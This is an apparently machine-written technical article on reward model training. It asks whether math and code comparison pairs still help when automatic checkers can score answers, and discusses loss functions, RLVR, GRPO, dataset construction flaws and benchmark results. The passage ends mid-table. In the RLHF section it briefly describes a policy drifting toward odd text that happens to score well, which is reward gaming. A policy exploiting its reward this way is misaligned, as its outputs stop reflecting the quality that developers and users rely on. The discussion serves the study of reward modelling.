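# Math and code comparison pairs in reward model training when answers can be checked automatically

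## Reward models, comparison pairs and automatic checkers

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score, higher for better answers. Developers use it to improve the policy, the language model that writes the answers. Most reward models learn from comparison pairs, also called preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other marked rejected. A general reward model learns from pairs on many kinds of prompt, such as chat, safety, mathematics and programming, and scores answers to all of them.

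In math and code, unlike other domains, a program can often decide whether an answer is right. This program, called a checker or verifier, might compare a final number with the known solution or run submitted code on tests. Developers now train policies directly on checkers' results, a method that *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes as "the dominant post-training recipe for mathematical reasoning". Yet the open datasets used to train general reward models still contain tens of thousands of math and code comparison pairs, and people who build these models disagree about whether the pairs are still worth including.

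### Learning a score from pairs

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number, the score $r(x, y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A comparison pair doesn't fix what that number should be, only which of two answers should get the higher one. To get from scores to labels, developers borrow a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives every item a positive strength $p$, and the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. A neural network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on post-training, writes each strength as $e^{r}$ and divides top and bottom by the chosen answer's term:

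$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Suppose the model scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 gives a preference probability of about 0.69. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

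In the example the loss is 0.37. With the two scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17. Each training step pushes to widen the gap with a strength equal to one minus the probability, so the push is more than twice as strong for the swapped pair (0.69 against 0.31). A pair that the model already ranks correctly with a gap of 5 has almost no effect.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so training never directly compares answers to different prompts. A right answer to a hard problem can therefore score below a wrong answer to an easy one without penalty, whereas a checker's verdict means the same thing on every problem.

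The loss is the same whether the chosen answer was preferred by a human annotator, rated higher by another model, or simply correct. A correctness pair consists of a right answer and a wrong one. Some papers call a model trained on such pairs an "outcome reward model", which Lambert considers a confusion because the model is still a preference model that uses correctness as its preference. In the stricter sense, an outcome reward model learns from single answers labeled right or wrong and outputs a probability of correctness at every token (a word or piece of a word). In a general reward model, math pairs and chat pairs use the same loss and change the same weights, so the math pairs may well affect how the model scores chat.

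Some newer systems, called generative reward models, write a judgment before they score or choose. They can also learn from comparison pairs. In the common method, described in *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the model gets both answers, writes a critique and names a winner, and training rewards it when its choice matches the label.

### The training mixture

Most developers combine existing datasets into a training mixture rather than collecting all their pairs themselves, and in doing so they decide, on purpose or by default, how much of the mixture is math and code.

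*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows how much one filtering rule can change the mix of tasks in a preference dataset. The team began with about 378,000 pairs from seven public sources and kept 81,973. Most came from Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets that sorts its prompts by task. They wanted a small collection aimed at abilities such as math and code, so they kept the top 30% of Magpie's math pairs and the top 30% of its coding pairs, but only the top 10% of everything else. Math made up 49.8% of the resulting Magpie portion and coding 13.8%. Their counts imply that keeping the same percentage of every task would have left math near 29% and coding near 8%. The Magpie math and coding pairs alone make up about 46% of the whole mixture.

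Other teams have settled on quite different mixtures:

- *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) started from the Skywork pairs but dropped one source, Magpie Ultra, because of spurious correlations in its math and coding data. In the count by Liu and colleagues that source supplied 27,785 pairs, a third of the total.
- *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists two math sources with 27,713 pairs between them, next to 8,000 code pairs and 9,371 safety pairs.
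- Su and colleagues restrict themselves to math, code and safety.
- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for general-purpose reasoning models, trains the reward model for its human-feedback phase on 82,000 pairs. One of the sources, HelpSteer3, covers science and code as well as general prompts.

Combining sources of comparison pairs tends to help. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on the Skywork pairs, on a larger mixture of 270,000 pairs from the Tülu 3 project, and on both together. The combination had the best average on their benchmark for every starting model they tried. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the averages were 70.5 for Skywork, 69.4 for Tülu and 72.8 for both. But comparing whole mixtures can't isolate the effect of the math and code pairs, because the other pairs change too.

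### Reinforcement learning and best-of-N

A trained reward model has two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Repeated over many thousands of prompts, this can go wrong in a particular way. The score is only a learned stand-in for quality, and the policy may drift toward odd or repetitive text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

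$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before reinforcement learning, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In practice, the algorithm estimates this divergence by comparing the log-probabilities that the two models give each token of the same text. A token with probability 0.4 under the policy and 0.2 under the frozen copy adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the estimate. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for diverging from the frozen copy.

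In best-of-N, the policy writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. This does not change the policy's weights. Malik and colleagues used N = 16 to test reward models this way. Only the ranking within one prompt matters, so scores on different prompts don't need a common zero. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring answers.

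### Checkers in place of the learned score

Checkers for math can be very simple. GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school word problems, each with a known numerical answer. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) takes the last number in the policy's response and compares it with the reference answer. If a response to a problem about eggs ends with "so 18 are left", the checker extracts 18 and marks it correct if the reference answer is 18. Other checkers parse the mathematics, so that 1/2 and 0.5 can count as the same answer.

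For code, the checker runs the program. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses a typical rule, counting a solution as correct only if it passes every test case that comes with the problem. For example, a problem might ask for a function that returns the median of a list. One test might check that the function returns 2 for the list 3, 1, 2, and another that it returns 2.5 for 1, 2, 3, 4. A program that sorts the list and always returns a single middle element passes the first test but fails the second, so it counts as incorrect.

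Neither program evaluates the reasoning or the style, and both can reject right answers (false negatives) or accept wrong ones (false positives). Both also need a reference solution or a set of tests prepared in advance. Training problems come with these, but a question that a user has just typed usually doesn't, so best-of-N has to use some other kind of score for it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) puts the checker where the reward model used to be. Lambert and colleagues, who introduced the name, write the objective as

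$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, v(x,y) \,\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 10$. Compared with the RLHF objective, only the first term has changed: $v$ stands where $r$ stood. For their final 8-billion-parameter model they set $\beta$ to 0.05, at which price a divergence of 20 costs one point out of the ten for a correct answer. Many later projects lower the penalty or leave it out. The reasoning, as Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of the same course, explains it, is that a verdict on correctness gives the policy less to exploit than a learned score does.

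### When a group of answers carries no signal

The training algorithm still has to turn a reward into a change of weights, and for that it needs to know whether an answer did better or worse than expected. Group-relative training gets its expectation from the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. The best-known version is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which came out of the DeepSeekMath project. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the formula for the advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $G$:

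$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose a checker scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, and one of four answers is right. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

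Now suppose all four answers are right. Every reward equals the mean, so the numerators and the standard deviation are all zero. The formula gives zero divided by zero, and standard implementations set the advantages to zero. *ExTra* (2026) includes a short proof that the reward part of GRPO's objective then has zero gradient. Each term is the advantage multiplied by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's, so with zero advantages the reward part is zero whatever the weights are. Only the KL penalty, if the developers use one, still moves the policy. The same happens when all four answers are wrong. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) points out that with right-or-wrong rewards, these are the only two cases in which all the advantages are zero.

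Measurements also show the effect. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, that a small math model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. During training on these problems, the advantage vanished and the KL term dominated the updates.

Uniform groups, in which the answers are all right or all wrong, become common as a policy improves. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time and each group holds eight independent answers, all eight are right in about 43% of groups ($0.9^8$). At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups are uniform. *EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys several remedies, including DAPO, which detects uniform groups and resamples, and GRESO, which tries to predict uninformative prompts and skip them.

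A reward model rarely gives every answer in a group the same score, so the group almost always provides a training signal. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Four correct answers with reward model scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.00 get the same advantages as one correct answer and three wrong ones. The policy learns something useful from this only if the 0.01 difference reflects a better solution.

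PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older algorithm, uses a value model, a second network that predicts, at each token of a partial answer, how much reward is still to come. PPO makes tokens more likely when the outcome is better than predicted. Developers often start the value model from the weights of a reward model, as Lambert and colleagues did even when a checker supplied the reward.

A reward model can affect math training without scoring any math answers. It may also have to rank solutions to problems that have no reference answer, or score the explanation around a result that a checker has already confirmed. Training it on math and code pairs may also change how it scores ordinary chat. If checkers supply the policy's math and code rewards, what does a general reward model gain from math and code pairs, and in which uses does the gain appear?

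## How math and code pairs are made, and what can be wrong with them

A comparison pair records which answer should score higher, but not why. The reward model will learn any difference that regularly separates chosen answers from rejected ones, such as a correct derivation, a longer explanation or a formatting slip. What it can learn from a math or code pair therefore depends on how the pair's makers chose the winner and how else the two answers differ.

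### Solutions sorted by a checker

The most direct method starts with a problem that has a known answer. A model writes several solutions, a checker compares each final answer with the reference, and the developers pair a solution that passed with one that failed. Suppose a $40 shirt is 25% off and a 10% tax applies to the reduced price. One solution gets $33 and another gets $34. The checker accepts only the first, so it becomes the chosen solution. For code, the chosen program passes the tests and the rejected one fails.

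The label guarantees only that the final answer matched. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, so a checker would accept that solution even though the method is invalid. A checker can also reject a correct answer. If it can't match 0.5 with 1/2, the rejected solution may be as correct as the chosen one, and training on the pair then favors fractions over decimals.

These pairs repeat information that developers could use directly in RLVR, since the checker has to run before a pair can be made. RLVR would also apply the checker's verdicts to fresh answers from the policy instead of stored ones. A group of answers that are all right or all wrong yields no pair, just as it gives no training signal in RLVR. The benefit of training a reward model on the pairs is that it can later score answers to problems with no reference answer.

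If developers' own model always solves a problem, they could get a wrong answer from a weaker model. But then the two answers come from different models as well as differing in correctness, and the reward model might learn to recognize which model wrote each one.

### Pairs that differ in one step

Grading a whole solution doesn't show where it went wrong. The 34-dollar solution, for example, gets the discount right and only the tax wrong. *Step-DPO* (2024) builds each pair at the step where the error occurs. Its dataset, Math-Step-DPO-10K, has roughly 10,000 entries, each with a problem, the reasoning steps so far, a chosen next step and a rejected next step. For the shirt, both candidates would follow the line "the reduced price is 30 dollars". The chosen step takes 10% of 30, and the rejected step takes 10% of 40. The pipeline collects solutions with errors, locates the faulty step in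 each, and writes a correct step to replace it.

The developers made the dataset for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparison pairs without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO raises the probability of the entire chosen solution and lowers that of the entire rejected one, including any correct steps at its start. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) explains that the step-level version changes only the probabilities of the two competing next steps.

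A final-answer checker can't find the faulty step in a solution. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), the Step-DPO pairs rely on stronger language models to find it. Their labels therefore offer a weaker guarantee than a checker's verdict, since a strong model can mark the wrong step. But they show where a solution went wrong, which is information that RLVR with a final-answer checker lacks.

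The chosen step comes from the model to be trained. *Step-DPO* found that such self-generated text works better in DPO than text from humans or GPT-4, which differs from what the model would write itself. With these pairs, models of more than 70 billion parameters gained nearly 3% in accuracy on MATH in fewer than 500 training steps. These results are for policies, but self-generated steps should have a different advantage for a reward model. Because the same model wrote both candidates, the reward model can't tell them apart by author.

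Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used the whole dataset to train *RM-R1*, a family of generative reward models. A model trained this way has to compare solutions that stop partway, which is a different task from comparing two finished answers.

### Working code and a planted bug

Developers can deliberately create the wrong answer in a code pair. For Code-Preference-Pairs, which Vezora published on Hugging Face in 2024, a model introduces bugs into existing code, according to Chen and colleagues. Later edits include swapping the broken and corrected versions and removing comments about the error.

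For example, a pair can contain a working and a broken version of a function meant to return the largest number in a list. The working version starts with the first number and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one. The broken version starts with zero instead, so it gives the right result for 3, 8, 5 but returns 0 for −3, −1. The two programs have the same layout and variable names and nearly the same text, so a reward model has little besides the bug to distinguish them. Removing comments matters because a comment explaining the bug would reveal the label.

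This label assumes that the instruction to break the program worked. The procedure that Chen and colleagues describe doesn't run either version, so a planted bug could be harmless, and the original could already have had a bug. Planted bugs may also differ from the mistakes a policy makes without being told to. But the method doesn't need unit tests, so it can cover programs that RLVR can't check.

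*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) audited five open preference datasets by scoring every pair with a separate reward model. The scores matched the labels more often in Code-Preference-Pairs than in the other four. But in some of its pairs, the two programs do the same thing and the chosen one just has more comments. A reward model can learn from those pairs to favor comments, which may be useful but don't affect whether the code works.

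Code-Preference-Pairs does contain usable information about code. Djuhera and colleagues trained policies with DPO on each of the five datasets and tested them on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with unit tests. Code-Preference-Pairs gave the best scores, raising a Llama model from 57.9% to 70.7% and a Qwen model from 72.7% to 84.5%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the same training lowered the Llama model's score from 55.0% to 45.1% and barely changed the Qwen model's.

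### Answers ranked by another model

Most of the math pairs in the Skywork collection come from the Magpie datasets, in which a language model writes both the prompts and the answers. According to Liu and colleagues, an existing reward model called ArmoRM scores five answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. UltraFeedback, another widely used dataset, relies on ratings by GPT-4.

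This procedure produces a winner and a loser whether or not the answers differ in correctness. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, five independent answers will all be correct in 59% of cases ($0.9^5$). ArmoRM will still rank them, and the resulting pair can only teach which kinds of explanation ArmoRM scores higher. When the answers do differ in correctness, ArmoRM can rank a wrong one above a right one. For example, a neat, friendly solution that taxes the full price of the shirt might well outscore the bare answer "33 dollars". High ratings for helpfulness or honesty don't establish correctness, because a solution can explain every step, state what is uncertain and still get the calculation wrong.

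Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those of two 70-billion-parameter models. They attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and corrected for it by hand, subtracting 0.1 from every score in the small model's dataset and 0.05 from every score in one of the other datasets. The correction affected which pairs entered the collection but couldn't change which answer had won within a pair.

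They selected pairs by ranking them on the average of the two scores, which also favors pairs where ArmoRM gave even the rejected answer a high score. For example, a pair scored 0.9 and 0.8 comes ahead of one scored 0.95 and 0.4. In math, pairs with two high scores are presumably the most likely to contain two correct solutions.

HelpSteer2, another Skywork source, has separate human ratings for each answer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Liu and colleagues kept the pairs whose chosen answer had the higher helpfulness rating, so even with human ratings, the chosen answer could be the one rated less correct.

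In the audit by Djuhera and colleagues, the separate reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and two broader mixtures, TuluDPO and ORPO. The other 20–30% of labels are not necessarily wrong, because the auditing model makes mistakes too. If the labels and the model were each right 85% of the time, with independent errors, they would agree on about 75% of pairs ($0.85^2 + 0.15^2$). Perfect labels and a model that was right 75% of the time would give the same figure. A recipe that removed the disputed pairs and also filtered by prompt quality and task produced a smaller and better DPO mixture, but the filters did much less well separately.

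### The stray marker in magpie_ultra

Magpie Ultra, which appears in the Skywork files as magpie_ultra, had a more basic defect. It is the source that *Reason Only When Needed* left out of its mixture. Chen and colleagues report that its rejected answers, but not its chosen ones, consistently contain a token that opens a new turn in a chat transcript. The chosen answers are also typically a single turn, whereas the rejected ones run on into several. Magpie Ultra makes up about 30% of the Skywork collection and consists mainly of math and code.

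Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, print some of these pairs. One problem asks for $x$ in

$$1 + 5x + 9x^2 + 13x^3 + \cdots = 85$$

The chosen answer identifies the type of series and starts to sum it. The rejected answer comments on the coefficients, ends its turn, and continues the conversation as the user. A reward model can reduce its training loss on this pair by lowering the score whenever the turn marker appears, without working out that the solution is 4/5 or even following the derivation.

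Once the reward model has learned that rule, it learns little more from these pairs. The version of the collection that Wang and colleagues used has 22,624 magpie_ultra pairs. If the marker alone creates a score gap of 5, all of them together affect training about as much as 300 pairs on which the model is undecided. The rule would also be useless for choosing between two ordinary solutions, because neither has stray markers.

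These pairs are too easy, though their labels are not exactly wrong, since an answer that goes on to impersonate the user is a bad answer. The chosen answer can also be wrong even when the rejected one has this defect. In another printed pair, the problem is to find the probability of getting fewer heads than tails in ten coin flips. The chosen answer lists the cases of one, two, three and four heads but omits the case of no heads, so it covers 385 of the 1,024 possible outcomes instead of 386. The rejected answer gives about 25%, while the correct probability is about 38%.

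It is unclear which model wrote the rejected answers. Liu and colleagues list the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 405B as the source of all the answers. Wang and colleagues write that the rejected ones came from a base model, which is trained only to continue text. That would explain the defect, since a base model tends to continue the transcript after the answer is finished. It would also mean that the chosen and rejected answers throughout this source come from different models, a difference that would remain even if the marker were deleted.

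Chen and colleagues entirely dropped magpie_ultra, a faulty source of math and code pairs. Their mixture still includes 8,000 pairs from Code-Preference-Pairs and the 10,000 step-level math pairs.

### Estimating what each pair contributes

Wang and colleagues estimated how each training pair affects a reward model, rather than directly comparing models trained with and without magpie_ultra. They trained a reward model on the Skywork pairs, starting from Gemma 2 9B, and then made many slightly altered versions by training it further with random noise while keeping the weights close to the original. For each version, they recorded the loss on individual training pairs and on groups of test pairs. If versions with lower loss on a training pair also tend to have lower loss on a test group, giving that pair more weight should improve results on the group.

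The measure is called a susceptibility:

$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell - L\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the loss on the test group, $\ell$ the loss on the training pair and $L$ the average training loss. Suppose three versions have values of $\ell - L$ of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and test losses of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58. The covariance is about 0.0013, so the susceptibility is about −0.0013. A negative susceptibility means that giving the pair more weight lowers the test loss.

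The test groups come from RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark that presents right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The right answer is more elaborate on the Easy split, the styles match on Normal, and the wrong answer is more elaborate on Hard. A reward model that gives higher scores for length and formatting does well on Easy and badly on Hard. The table gives average susceptibilities, multiplied by 1,000.

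| Test domain | magpie_ultra, Easy | magpie_ultra, Normal | magpie_ultra, Hard | All pairs, Normal | OffsetBias, Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | −18.7 | −6.6 | +3.5 | −8.1 | −9.5 |
| Code | −10.0 | −7.5 | −5.7 | −9.1 | −10.4 |
| Chat | −12.2 | −4.4 | −5.1 | −8.4 | −15.3 |
| Harmful requests to refuse | −18.7 | −9.1 | −0.1 | −17.6 | −35.9 |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | −5.0 | −1.5 | +1.4 | +2.3 | +14.2 |

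Most of the magpie_ultra values are negative, so Wang and colleagues consider the pairs generally beneficial. The pairs probably do have some effect. For comparison, the raw collection included 2,504 pairs that truncation had reduced to two identical answers, from which a model can learn nothing, and their values lay between −2 and +0.5 on the same scale. But on math, giving magpie_ultra extra weight helps most when the right answer is also the more elaborate one, and does slight harm when the wrong answer is more elaborate. The pairs therefore seem to teach style more than mathematics. In all three printed examples, the chosen answer has a heading for each step and the rejected answer has none.

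The comparison with OffsetBias casts some doubt on the view that a reward model needs math pairs to judge math well. OffsetBias consists of general chat pairs whose rejected answers look polished but contain specific errors, such as a long answer about air pollution to a question about water pollution. With style matched, its average pair was estimated to help more on math and code than the average magpie_ultra pair, although most of magpie_ultra is math and code.

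The gap on math is small, and these averages have no error bars. They also measure the effect of slightly increasing the weight on pairs that the model has already trained on. Extra weight on a source can help little even if the model learned a lot from that source earlier.

Wang and colleagues then ran the calculation in reverse, which they call patterning. They chose target changes in the test losses, higher on Easy and lower on Hard, and solved for the pair weights that should produce them. They then trained a new model with those weights, swapping the chosen and rejected answers if a weight was negative. Average accuracy over five runs rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy, while the overall score hardly changed. They used the same benchmark to set the targets and measure the result, but accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by only 1.4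 points.

As a side effect, the new weights cut accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy split for harmless requests that sound alarming. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 pairs in which a long, helpful answer beats a short refusal. The weights had worked against longer answers everywhere, even where the longer answer was better. Resetting the weights of those pairs to 1 raised accuracy to 83.0%.

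A second set of targets, specified separately for each domain, avoided the collapse but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. It gave magpie_ultra systematically less weight and OffsetBias more. On math, Hard accuracy rose from 21.4% to 44.1% and Easy accuracy fell from 88.7% to 71.5%. With style matched, accuracy fell from 60.6% to 58.8% on math and from 52.2% to 52.0% on code, barely better than chance. The new weights made the model rely less on style in math but no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. None of these runs removed magpie_ultra, so the harm done by the stray marker itself remains unmeasured.

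## What math and code pairs do to a general reward model

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets and mixtures, then tested each model on seven benchmarks. Most of the math and code sets produced poor general reward models. But developers rarely use these pairs alone, and experiments that combine them with other data give better results.

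### One dataset at a time

Two of the benchmarks, PPE Preference and RMB, mainly test general preferences. PPE Preference measures agreement with people who chose between two chatbot answers, and RMB covers everyday requests. PPE Correctness and JudgeBench measure how often a reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong one in math, code and other subjects. RM-Bench and the two versions of RewardBench combine several domains.

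The table gives some of the results, in percent. AceCodePair ranks programs by the tests they pass, UltraInteract contains math, code and logic pairs, and Arena 55K contains votes by chatbot users.

| Training data | PPE Preference | RMB | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets combined | 65.5 | 73.7 | 63.3 | 64.0 | 70.2 | 79.5 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
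| UltraFeedback | 64.4 | 68.2 | 61.8 | 65.6 | 71.8 | 85.0 | 64.7 | 68.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 70.4 | 87.2 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| AceCodePair | 56.6 | 57.2 | 59.7 | 65.0 | 72.5 | 80.6 | 63.1 | 65.0 |
| UltraInteract | 60.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 | 61.4 | 69.8 | 81.3 | 47.4 | 63.5 |
| Arena 55K | 67.1 | 59.0 | 64.0 | 62.8 | 55.6 | 75.0 | 54.3 | 62.5 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 58.1 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 61.6 |
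| Math-Step-DPO-10K | 55.1 | 53.4 | 58.2 | 61.0 | 67.5 | 73.8 | 52.6 | 60.2 |
| OffsetBias | 51.3 | 52.2 | 57.7 | 57.2 | 63.5 | 68.5 | 55.3 | 57.9 |
| Magpie Ultra | 57.6 | 52.3 | 55.4 | 56.5 | 58.6 | 68.1 | 40.0 | 55.5 |

Training on Code-Preference-Pairs gave an average score 7.2 points below training on UltraFeedback, and Math-Step-DPO-10K gave one 8.6 points below. The gap varies a lot by benchmark, most clearly for AceCodePair. It scored 7.8 points below UltraFeedback on PPE Preference and 11 below on RMB, but only 2.1 below on PPE Correctness and slightly above on RM-Bench. A model trained only to recognize working programs can apparently judge correctness in other subjects almost as well as one trained on general preferences, but it is much worse at predicting which of two chat answers people prefer.

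Ordinary votes can produce that ability too. Arena 55K, which consists of such votes, scored 64.0 on PPE Correctness, second only to UltraInteract at 64.4. Math-Step-DPO-10K, in which a wrong step decides every pair, scored only 58.2.

The datasets also differ in size. Math-Step-DPO-10K has about 10,000 pairs, and AceCodePair has 300,000, judging by its full name. In their development runs, Liu and colleagues made one pass over the data in batches of 256, which would mean about 40 weight updates for the smaller set and 1,170 for the larger. If the single-dataset runs used the same settings, the Math-Step-DPO-10K model may just have had too little training.

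How the pairs were built also matters. Reward models trained on the code datasets AceCodePair, Code-Preference-Pairs and CodeUltraFeedback scored 63.1, 50.6 and 46.7 on RewardBench 2. Magpie Ultra, the source with the stray turn marker, had the second-lowest average of all 39 sources.

The same dataset can give very different results. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces more than 40,000 human-annotated samples, including science and coding tasks, and reports reward models that reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. In the single-dataset comparison, training on HelpSteer3 gave 70.4% and 62.7%. The two teams presumably used different starting models or settings, and the gaps of 12 and 11 points are larger than the average gap between UltraFeedback and the step-level math pairs. The higher scores also don't show how much the science and coding samples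 contributed.

A dataset's score when used alone is also a poor guide to its value in a mixture. OffsetBias averaged only 57.9 alone, but Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated that its pairs help a reward model on math and code when they are part of the Skywork collection. A good dataset may also add nothing that the others don't already cover. Training on everything at once gave an average of 68.9, half a point less than the best single mixture. Measuring what math and code pairs add requires changing their share of a mixture while keeping the rest the same.

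### Mixing UltraInteract with general pairs

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) created the UltraInteract dataset and used it to train a reward model, Eurus-RM-7B. They selected problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to solve, checked new solutions against the known answers, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. If a solution was wrong, GPT-4 criticized it and the model tried again, which could yield another pair. About 52% of the 219,819 pairs are math and 44% are code, with logic making up the rest.

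They removed programs with syntax errors so that a reward model couldn't rely on such an easy cue. But they took the two solutions in a pair from different models for variety, so the reward model could still learn to recognize which model wrote a solution.

The full mixture for Eurus-RM-7B had about 460,000 pairs from UltraInteract (including 240,000 additional single-turn pairs), 340,000 from UltraFeedback, and 3,000 safety pairs from UltraSafety. Yuan and colleagues trained versions without some of these sources. The first four columns below are RewardBench categories, and the last three show agreement with human judgments on the AutoJ test set.

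| Training | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | AutoJ code | AutoJ math | AutoJ other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraInteract only | 95.1 | 61.1 | 63.7 | 73.4 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| With UltraFeedback | 96.5 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 81.7 | 66.7 | 61.1 | 65.0 |
| With UltraFeedback and UltraSafety | 96.5 | 65.3 | 80.7 | 87.0 | 67.5 | 62.5 | 63.6 |
| Full mixture, ordinary loss | 96.4 | 59.9 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 64.2 | 59.7 | 64.7 |

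Adding UltraFeedback, a set of general preference pairs, to the math, code and logic pairs improved this reward model almost everywhere. The largest gain was on code, where agreement with human judgments rose by 10.9 points. The RewardBench reasoning score rose by 8.3 points. So general pairs made the model better at judging reasoning, although people usually hope that math and code pairs will improve a model's general judgments.

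In the next row, adding the UltraSafety pairs coincided with a rise of 5.3 points in reasoning, even though they make up less than 0.4% of the mixture. It's hard to see how 3,000 safety pairs could improve performance on math and code that much. More likely, scores in this category can vary by several points between training runs.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that UltraInteract improves reasoning without sacrificing other abilities. But every version they compare was trained on UltraInteract, so the comparison lacks its most important control, a model trained only on UltraFeedback and UltraSafety.

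They did test a change in how the model learns from the UltraInteract pairs. The ordinary loss only widens the gap between two scores. For these pairs, Yuan and colleagues added two terms that push the score of a correct answer above zero and the score of an incorrect one below it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_c - r_r) - \log\sigma(r_c) - \log\sigma(-r_r)$$

Here $r_c$ is the score of the correct answer and $r_r$ is the score of the incorrect one. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the three terms are 0.37, 0.26 and 0.91. The last is the largest because the incorrect answer has a positive score, which the ordinary loss would not penalize as long as the correct answer scored higher. Penalizing a positive score makes sense for correctness pairs, where one answer is wrong in itself, but less so for chat, where the rejected answer may be good.

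With the same data but without the added terms, the reasoning score fell from 87.0 to 77.5, and the score on Chat-Hard, a category of deliberately tricky chat comparisons, fell from 65.3 to 59.9. A stronger signal from the math and code pairs therefore seems to have helped with some chat comparisons too, though a 5-point difference between single runs is weak evidence.

### Adding code pairs to a finished reward model

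In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing what code pairs add. They took Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, which had already been trained on 26 million pairs of many kinds, and trained them further on code alone.

They made the pairs by training a policy with RLVR on 24,000 programming problems with verified tests and saving its attempts. In each pair, the chosen program passed every test and the rejected one failed at least one. They discarded attempts from the first 100 training steps, which left 52,574 pairs. They then added a rejected program written for a different problem to about 30% of the samples, so that the reward model would learn to check whether the code addressed the question.

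All the attempts came from one policy, so the reward model had little opportunity to separate chosen from rejected programs by which model wrote them. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench before and after the extra training. In RM-Bench's Hard split, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

| Model size | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
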